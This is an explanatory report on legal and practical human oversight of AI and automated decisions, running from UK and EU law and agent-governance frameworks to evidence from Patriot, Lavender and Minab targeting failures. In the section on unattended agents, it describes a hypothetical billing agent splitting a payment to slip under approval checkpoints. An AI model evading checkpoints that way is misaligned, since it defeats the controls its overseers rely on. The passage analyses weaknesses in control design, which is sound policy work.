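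For those banks and employers, the regulator published draft guidance in March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). "ADM" stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer must:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
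- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks don't count. Designing the system doesn't count either, because designers do their work long before the software makes a decision about a particular person. Israel took nearly the opposite view of weapon design in the UN talks.

One of the ICO's examples is less demanding than the list. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a personnel manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement but does not say how closely the manager has to look at the data or whether the employee's explanation matters.

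The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on May 29. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Arnold &amp; Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026), a statutory code is to follow, and courts must take it into account. Until then, the definition is in force, but organizations have only draft guidance on what it requires.

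### Which British change weighs more

The loosening matters more for most people, because it removes a requirement that companies had to meet before they could automate a decision. The new definition largely puts into statute a test that regulators already applied.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million under the EU's rules. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

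Uber said that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Courts may not uphold the fine, since they have overturned or sent back other large data protection penalties.

Under the new British rules, a platform could lawfully use software to suspend a driver and offer a human review afterwards, provided it told the driver about the decision and met the other safeguards. A driver who can't work until a reviewer reads the appeal loses days or weeks of income.

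A serious argument for reviewing decisions afterwards is that staff can spend longer on each case. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and can pay for 100 hours of human review. If staff have to look at every application, each gets 36 seconds, which encourages the token review that regulators object to. If 200 applicants challenge the result and staff review only those, each gets half an hour. But this helps only people who know they can challenge a decision and have the time and confidence to do so, and errors that nobody contests go uncorrected.

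The definition matters more to people whose cases involve sensitive data, because the restriction still applies to them and an employer or insurer can't avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. It also matters to companies that had classified their software as only assisting human decisions. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Many of them had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

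Under Britain's new rule, which defines automated decisions more clearly, a job applicant rejected by such a tool has a firmer claim to information and a human review. The old rule, however, also required the employer to qualify for an exception before using the tool this way. An employer who could have read the applications would find it hard to argue that the tool was necessary for a contract, and consent means little when the applicant needs the job.

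### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The article would list the cases in which organizations may make automated decisions, instead of opening with a right "not to be subject to" them. The permitted grounds would still be contract, law and explicit consent. Since the Court already treats the article as a prohibition that applies without anyone invoking it, this rewording alone might change little.

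The new language on contracts would change more, because an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Today, Maria could argue that the bank did not need software to refuse her, because its loan officers could have decided. The proposal would defeat that argument. Banks would gain certainty about the disputed word "necessary", but the word would require much less than it seems to. The proposal does not define "solely", so the token-gesture test would remain a matter of guidance, and the reasoning in SCHUFA would still apply.

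The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve the wording before it can take effect. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, an undated reference page that already records the British replacement, lists the original text as in force in the EU. In October 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) described Article 22 as restricting decisions taken "without meaningful human involvement", although Article 22 does not contain the word "meaningful".

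## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and in rules for AI agents

The GDPR's test of human involvement applies to individual decisions, such as the refusal of a particular loan. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies earlier, requiring the company that builds the software to design it so that people can oversee it. Lawmakers took the Act's term for this, "human oversight", from a group of advisers who still used phrases like "human in the loop".

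### From three labels to none

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group put "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements and named three ways to achieve the oversight:

- Human-in-the-loop: people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- Human-on-the-loop: people can intervene while engineers design the system, and they monitor it in operation.
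- Human-in-command: people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it, if at all.

The first two differ in meaning from the military terms of the same name. The expert group required a human in the loop only to be able to intervene, not to approve each action. A clerk who could reject any of the software's decisions but never looked at one would therefore count. The group also thought that having a human in the loop was in many cases neither possible nor desirable.

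The guidelines had no legal force. They included a useful rule of thumb: the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) described four possible forms of human oversight in terms of what people would do. A person could validate the software's output, such as a refusal of social security benefits, before it took effect. A person could instead review the output after it took effect, as with a refused credit card application. A person could watch a system while it ran, such as a driverless car, and stop it. Designers could also build in limits, such as making a car stop driving itself in poor visibility.

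Only the first of these would have put a human in the loop in the strict sense, and the Commission did not make it a general rule. Article 14 of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the proposal for the Act, left the choice of arrangement open and required that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. The final wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, kept that approach, and neither version of the article uses any of the three labels from 2019. Parliament and the member states did change several details:

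| Point | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What overseers can understand | "Fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations | "Properly understand" the relevant ones | Looser, but achievable |
| Qualifier on overseers' abilities | "As appropriate to the circumstances" | "As appropriate and proportionate" | Slightly looser |
| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure | The system must also halt in a safe state | Stricter |
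| Biometric matches | Two people confirm | Two competent people confirm separately, with exceptions for police and borders | Stricter, except where the exceptions apply |
| Staff who oversee | No duty to assign competent people | Competence, training, authority and support | Stricter |

The first change replaced a duty that companies could not have met, since nobody could honestly claim to understand a large language model "fully". The change in the last row matters most, because the proposal would have regulated the system's controls without requiring that a competent person use them.

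Koulu, in *Human Control over Automation*, a critical study of EU policy before the Act, noted that people often take ethical AI to require human control. The Act requires less than human approval of every decision, but no earlier EU rule had required such approval for AI in general. The Act therefore removed no duty by dropping the loop labels, and it gave the advisers' idea of oversight legal force for the first time.

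### What Article 14 requires of the system

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Some are listed in the Act's Annex III, including software for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and assessing benefit claims. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants. Under the first paragraph of Article 14, the software's maker, the "provider", must design such systems so that they can be "effectively overseen" by people while they are in use. Human judgment at the design stage is therefore not enough, although Israel argued in the UN talks that it can be for weapons. The paragraph requires the provider to make oversight possible, but it does not require a recruiter to look at any particular application.

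Under the second paragraph, oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If recruiters are likely to reject everyone below the top fifty without reading further, the provider has to plan for that.

Under the third paragraph, oversight must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. The provider can build the measures into the software, specify them for the customer to carry out, or do both. A provider could therefore add few controls to the ranking screen and instead write in the instructions that a recruiter should read a sample of rejected applications.

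The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

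This is the same kind of qualifier as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the provider is the first to decide what it means. For most systems in Annex III, the provider also assesses its own compliance before sale. Unlike under the Pentagon's directive, public authorities can then inspect the system and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a court can review their decisions. Courts cannot begin settling what the phrase means until the duties apply.

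The clause on automation bias requires the least. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on software, and a short warning and a training video might be enough to comply. Article 14 does not require overseers to resist the tendency. It could have required more, for example by making providers test whether recruiters notice planted errors in the ranking.

The stop function is more concrete, but its value depends on the system. Stopping the applicant ranking delays the retailer somewhat. Stopping a machine that doses a patient's medicine could be dangerous, which is why the negotiators' addition about a safe state was important. A stop button also does little about an error in one application, because the recruiter would not know that anything had gone wrong. The recruiter would need the reasons for the ranking, so for this software the duty to make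 outputs interpretable protects applicants more than the stop button.

In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* finds that the Act clearly calls for oversight but is unclear about particular duties. EDPS (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, defines human oversight as the "active involvement of at least one human operator" in monitoring a system and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene. A recruiter who never opens the software's ranking would not meet that definition, though the software could still comply with Article 14.

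### Two people for a face match

The strictest rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover phone locks or passport gates that only check whether people are who they claim to be.

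This is one of the few places where the Act requires human approval before anyone acts. Compliance is easy to check because Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified a match. The Act's explanatory recitals allow the operator to be one of the two verifiers.

The word "separately" is important. Suppose a careful checker wrongly accepts one false match in ten. Two such checkers working independently would both accept only one in a hundred. If the second sees that the first has confirmed the match and does the same, the figure stays close to one in ten. Even checkers who work separately may make the same mistake, because they look at the same blurred picture.

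The exceptions to the two-person rule cover its most important users. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A member state can therefore exempt its police by law, while a football club that scans for banned fans still needs two people to check each identification. Police can argue that they sometimes need to act quickly, for instance when a camera spots a kidnapped child, but the exception isn't limited to urgent cases. A wrong identification by the police also usually has worse consequences than one by a football club.

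Exempt police forces are still subject to other safeguards. Under *Article 26* of the AI Act, police who use an AI system to search recorded images for a suspect generally need authorization from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They may request it up to 48 hours afterward. They also may not make a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely on the output" of the system. As with "solely" in the GDPR, a police force might argue that a quick look by one officer is enough to avoid the rule.

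### The deployer's duty to assign people

Article 26 governs the "deployer", the organization that uses the system, which in the hiring example is the retailer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A recruiter who needs a manager's permission to depart from the ranking lacks authority. A recruiter who has the authority but no time to use it arguably lacks support, though Article 26 sets no minimum time per application.

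The retailer must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. This duty to suspend use is stronger than Article 14's stop-button requirement, under which the system only has to have a stop button.

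The provider must describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and the retailer must follow those instructions. If they require recruiters to read every application that the software rejects, the retailer has to arrange it. If they specify "periodic review", the retailer can decide how often, since Article 26 preserves its freedom to organize its own resources. Requiring a lot of reading makes the product harder to sell, so the provider has a commercial reason to require little oversight. Article 14 limits this, because the provider must ensure that people can oversee the system "effectively", whatever its customers would prefer.

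Splitting the duties is still sensible, because only the provider can add an explanation to the screen and only the retailer can decide which staff use it. But when oversight fails, the retailer can argue that the software gave its staff no reasons, and the provider can argue that the staff ignored its instructions.

### The military exclusion

The Act's human oversight rules do not apply to weapons, because Article 2 excludes AI systems that organizations sell or use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The text of Article 2 appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

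The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its technology. The Act does not apply to face-recognition software sold only to an army, but it does apply if the police later use the same software to look for suspects. A target-recommendation program could therefore lack every control in Article 14 and still be lawful under the Act, while a program that ranks job applicants could not.

### When the duties apply

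The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, or a year later for products, but an amending law postponed them. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on June 16, and the law took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendment came from the same Commission package as the pending proposal on Article 22 of the GDPR, but lawmakers handled it separately and faster.

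The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone and changed when, and to whom, they apply:

| System | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
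| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | August 2, 2030 |
| Older systems for private users | Only after a significant change in design | The same, with a later cut-off for "older" |

The exemption in the last row could matter for longer than the delay. A hiring program that reaches the market before December 2, 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling copies of the same model. The postponement gave companies sixteen more months to launch such systems. The exemption also covers deployers, so a retailer that uses an exempt program has no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer. Many systems will probably lose the exemption because software companies update their products often, but a company that wants to keep it has a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would improve oversight.

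Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. Member states had been slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act, and technical standards were late. A company that follows an official harmonized standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the standard will do much to settle what "effectively overseen" means in practice. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the new dates are partly meant to give companies the standards before the duties begin.

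The relevant standard is prEN 18229-1, a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, listed it in a non-binding guide to oversight written while the harmonized standards were awaiting approval. The Commission must also write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standard is late again.

The amending law loosened two other rules that affect oversight. The first is Article 4, which since February 2025 had required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to "support the development" of it, without guaranteeing any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need training under Article 26, but the duty is weaker for other staff who work with AI.

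Machinery has largely moved out of the Act and into its own EU regulation. By August 2028 the Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect Article 14, among others, but not Article 26. So the maker of an AI-controlled factory machine will have to make human oversight possible, but the factory's duty to provide trained people will depend on ordinary workplace-safety law.

### American rules for federal agencies

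The United States has no general counterpart to the AI Act. Its closest rules are memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. The Biden administration issued M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

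| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | A single category, "high-impact" |
| Human oversight | Agencies must identify the decisions that AI may not take without additional human oversight, intervention and accountability | Agencies must ensure oversight, intervention and accountability suited to high-impact uses |
| If nobody can intervene in time | A fail-safe is required | A fail-safe is required where practicable |
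| Operators | Training to interpret the output and counter automation bias | Training and assessment for the particular use |
| People affected | Human consideration of an appeal, where practicable | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
| Opting out | A human alternative, where practicable | No such requirement |

Both memoranda have a section on "additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability", but the 2025 text is looser. Under the 2024 version, an agency had to review its uses of AI and determine which decisions the software could not make alone, and an inspector could ask to see the result. Under the 2025 version, an agency must have oversight that suits the use, which it can claim to have without drawing up any list.

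The difference is smaller than it looks, because the 2024 memorandum let each agency decide what belonged on its list, and an agency could have concluded that very little did. Both versions also allowed an agency's chief AI officer to waive the requirements for a particular use. The loss of the opt-out is a clearer change, since a person who distrusted an agency's software could previously ask for a human from the start, where that was practicable, and now has to wait for a bad decision and appeal.

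Both memoranda are harder to evade than European data protection law in one respect, because they apply when the software's output is a "principal basis" for a significant decision. An agency cannot avoid them by having an official click "confirm", because the output would still be a principal basis. But they are weakly enforceable. They bind agencies, but an applicant cannot sue over a breach, and a new administration can rewrite them in its first months, as this one did. They also exclude national security systems.

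### South Korea's shorter rule

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, to arrange for human management and supervision of it and to keep documents that show what they did. The Act itself contains nothing like the list of abilities in Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and a company that neglects supervision can be fined only if it disobeys an official order to correct the problem. The government also said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines. Like the EU, South Korea exempts AI used only for defense or national security.

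### Agents that act unattended

All these rules fit software that produces a result for a person to consider. An AI agent instead pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, such as searching files, sending emails and making payments, and may work for hours without anyone watching. *Principle 01*, a voluntary statement by the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning, notes that nobody can review every action when a single task may involve hundreds of them, although reviewing none may sometimes be negligent.

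A hypothetical agent pays a company's bills overnight. It handles 200 invoices and takes ten actions on each, 2,000 in all. An accountant who spent 30 seconds approving each action would need almost 17 hours. The company would save nothing by using the agent, and the accountant would soon start approving actions without reading them.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 that addresses this problem. It recommends three main kinds of control instead of approval for each step.

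The first is to set limits on the agent before it starts. An organization should give it only the tools, data and permissions it needs for the task, and its own identity so that others can trace its actions. The company might let the billing agent pay only suppliers already on its list, up to €20,000 a night. If the agent goes wrong and nobody notices until morning, the company can lose at most €20,000 in payments.

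The framework then recommends checkpoints where people approve actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, and review unusual behavior. The company might require approval for any payment above €5,000 and any change to a supplier's bank details. If that produces fifteen requests a night, the accountant can spend four minutes on each and finish in an hour. The framework also recommends making requests easy to understand, training the people who approve them, and regularly auditing whether their oversight works.

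The framework's third recommendation is to assign responsibility to specific people and organizations, from the managers who set the agent's goals to the outside companies that supply the model and tools. Someone at the company would then be accountable for the €5,000 threshold. This is more useful than the Pentagon official's promise of a "responsible party" for autonomous systems, because the people responsible under the framework also control the agent's permissions.

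The approach resembles the limits on targets, area and duration in the UN drafts on autonomous weapons, and it has similar weaknesses. An agent could split a €9,000 bill into two payments of €4,500, and neither would reach a checkpoint. The nightly limit would still cap the loss, but only if the bank's software enforces it and the agent cannot change it. A limit on payments also does not stop the agent from emailing confidential prices to the wrong supplier, so the company has to anticipate each kind of harm and set a separate limit for it.

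Singapore's framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. It also lets the organization set the thresholds, so a company could put its only checkpoint at €1 million. Still, its recommendations can be more demanding than having a human approve everything without reading it, and 15 approvals by an accountant who understands them protect the company better than 2,000 given without understanding.

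In the EU, Article 14 will apply to an agent if its task is high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would qualify, but one that pays bills probably would not. Some of the abilities that Article 14 lists are hard to provide for the agents it covers. A recruiter can reverse a ranking before anyone has seen it, but cannot take back 300 rejection emails. A stop button may leave half the applicants with an interview and the other half with no answer, which is difficult to call a safe state. To let people oversee such an agent "effectively", a provider would have to add a checkpoint before the emails go out, although Article 14 does not mention checkpoints. The 2026 amendments include "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that describe which systems a certification body is competent to assess, but the code creates no duty of oversight.

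### What the Manchester Compact commits anyone to

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has raised a broader worry that people could lose control over how AI develops. In September 2026 he said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On November 30 he named the plan the Manchester Compact and set out the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems."

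According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham fears that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had briefed him on the risks. The institute told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

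The compact would rest on four "guardrails". The one closest to human oversight is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others concern openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. So far the announcement asks for much more than it promises:

| Who | What the announcement contains | Force |
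|---|---|---|
| British government | Put AI at the top of the G20 agenda; set up a cabinet committee on AI | Political promise |
| AI Security Institute | Publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami; offer its expertise to other countries | Political promise |
| AI companies | Be transparent and work with the institute | Request |
| Other governments | Agree on the four guardrails | Proposal |

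The announcement does not require companies to provide a stop button or governments to mandate one. Its legislation concerns cyber security, including a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If the G20 agrees to the compact in 2027, the result will probably be a political declaration, because the G20 does not make binding law. Its members already endorsed AI principles in 2019 that recommend safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", where appropriate to the context.

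The word "always" makes Burnham's principle sound stricter than those principles, but it leaves open what counts as control, as did Lord Astor's 2013 assurance about British weapons. Suppose AI agents at a laboratory design, train and test the next model over several weeks, and a director then signs a form to release it. The laboratory could say that a human remained in control. Burnham's first guardrail would rule out this process only if control meant that somebody could notice a problem during those weeks and step in.

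That guardrail could become a real standard if the institute's proposals specify which stages of AI development need human approval, what the people approving must be able to understand, and who outside the company checks. The requests for openness and independent experts are a step toward that. As of December 5, 2026, Britain had not yet published the text of a compact for signature.

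## What people assigned to oversee systems actually do

A rule requiring human control protects people only to the extent that overseers can notice mistakes and act on them. Evidence on whether they do comes from accident inquiries, experiments, soldiers' testimony and a software company's usage records. Little of it measures the share of errors that overseers catch in ordinary work, which lawmakers would most like to know.

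### The Patriot crews of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defense system has a semi-automatic mode, with an operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with the operator only on the loop. Engineers adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, far above ordinary air traffic. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriots in automatic mode seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles.

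During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were enemy ballistic missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Three aircrew died. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the error rate at 18 percent of engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, stressed that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or about 20,000 for each aircraft lost. Both figures are correct. The number of sorties helps explain why an occasional misidentification was likely, but the 18 percent rate is more relevant to human control, because a crew could have stopped each of the 11 engagements and should have stopped two.

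The F-18 was shot down even though commanders had just added a human safeguard. After the Tornado incident, they wanted a "second look" before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor searched for the missile and hit the F-18.

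This arrangement formally put a human in the loop, because the launchers could not fire until a person made them ready. The person who did so did not realize that it amounted to an order to fire.

The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained its crews "to trust the system's software". Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not tell the crews this in training. Hawley describes a culture of rote drills, with inexperienced people in key posts. Operators also had to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happened. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

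Patriot units were already required to have "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, officials confidently said they met the requirement even when this meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

Accident investigations can establish how oversight failed, but they reveal much less about how often it works, because cases in which an operator correctly holds fire aren't investigated. Hawley had also warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he had a position to defend, but he gave that warning 11 years in advance, so his criticism was not simply hindsight. The Defense Science Board also found causes beyond the crews. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", and the batteries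 received little information from other radars, so even better-trained operators would have been working with bad data.

After the second incident, the Air Force withdrew the Patriots' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defense. The Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft, but the tighter control also made it harder to stop ballistic missiles, which often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission. Hawley considers it luck that no more missiles came.

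### Nine thousand people and ten seconds

In an experiment, researchers can count correct decisions as well as mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had five practice rounds and ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some or all of the aircraft's features obscured. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

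Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice, but that includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. If right and wrong advice was evenly split, as the design suggests, the adviser disagreed only about half the time, so participants may have changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

The main finding is that participants with a little background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their predicted chance of switching was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If they are right, a short course in AI literacy could make an overseer more likely to defer to AI. But they measured participants'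 existing knowledge and didn't teach them about AI, so the experiment doesn't establish what a course would do.

It is also unclear how much of this switching was bias, because the switching rates combine changes that improved answers with changes that made them worse. Participants deferred to human advisers too, and switched most often when the adviser was a fully trained human analyst. They favored the AI only when the adviser was still in training. Part of the apparent automation bias may be ordinary reliance on any adviser that seems more knowledgeable.

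The participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has no good reason to stick with a first answer. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft in real life, but even junior personnel should get more than five rounds of practice. Participants were about one percentage point less likely to switch for each extra practice round they got right.

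### Twenty seconds per target

Survey participants could give wrong answers without anyone dying. The most detailed public account of how people oversee these systems in wartime is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a program called Lavender that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

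A senior officer, called B. in the article, reported spending about 20 seconds on each target to check that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women. An assessment of the expected harm to civilians followed. B. said they had "zero added value as a human" beyond a stamp of approval.

If officers had reviewed all 37,000 people at this speed, they would have needed 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. The number is only illustrative, because 37,000 is how many people the software marked, and the article does not say how many of them officers reviewed. It is still useful for comparing a 20-second check with longer ones:

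| Time per person | Total review time | Working days for 50 officers, at 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | Half a day |
| 2 minutes | 1,233 hours | 3 days |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 15 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 93 days |

A modest team could have spent ten minutes on each person and finished in three working weeks. B. also spoke of doing "dozens" of checks a day, and sixty 20-second checks take only 20 minutes. A shortage of hours therefore does not fully explain why the checks were so short. Another officer's explanation was that a junior militant was not worth the "manpower and time".

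According to the officers, intelligence staff also manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that 90 percent were correct, and about two weeks into the war the army approved sweeping use of the lists. Sampling is a form of oversight that gives commanders a reasonable estimate of how many mistakes to expect, but it doesn't identify everyone who was wrongly listed. At a 10 percent error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would not have belonged on the list. Checking that targets were men would have removed any women among them, but not a son or brother carrying a militant's old phone, which B. described as a common error.

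The 90 percent figure may also not have held over time. B. said that on days without enough targets, the officers lowered the score required for an attack, which let in weaker matches. If so, the sample was drawn from a stricter version of the list than the one in use.

B. also defended the method, saying that a statistical mechanism deserved more trust than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Human reviewers can be vengeful as well as careless. That is a reason to let software rank suspects, but not a reason to skip checking its rankings for mistakes.

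The Israeli army rejects the officers' account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that cannot be the sole basis for choosing a target. According to the statement, a trained analyst must always identify the target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides on the strike after an individual assessment. The IDF also told the Guardian that the system was "simply a database" and denied that it was a list of people eligible for attack.

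Much of the army's statement describes procedures. The officers describe what they did, but they also dispute the army's account of the procedures, so the two accounts can't both be entirely true. The officers say that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order, with no requirement to examine the underlying intelligence. Fortune (2024) could not verify their claims, and six people may have seen only part of the operation. But several of them described their own part in killing civilians, which people rarely invent. Records of how long analysts spent on each target would settle much of the dispute, but the army's statement doesn't include those times.

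### The school in Minab

The United States relied on AI-assisted targeting on a larger scale in the war against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir's software. The total reached 13,000 within a month. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

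A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, which is a reason to ask how many people reviewed them. Reviewers working in parallel could have spent much longer on each target. If each target went to one person, three eight-hour shifts of a hundred reviewers each could have spent more than two hours on every target. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their designers intended and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

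One strike on the first day hit a primary school in the town of Minab and reportedly killed more than 120 children. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, but the admiral who heads Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg reporting. US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

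A reviewer who consulted those databases would have found that everything matched. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but someone had to compare them with older images to notice the changes. Without that comparison, reviewers "would have had little reason to doubt" that the area was military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, so someone had apparently got the right answer, but it did not reach the people who needed it.

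In Minab, even a longer check would have failed unless the reviewer consulted a second source, because the entry was outdated. The Israeli officers described a different failure, in which the check was too short to find errors.

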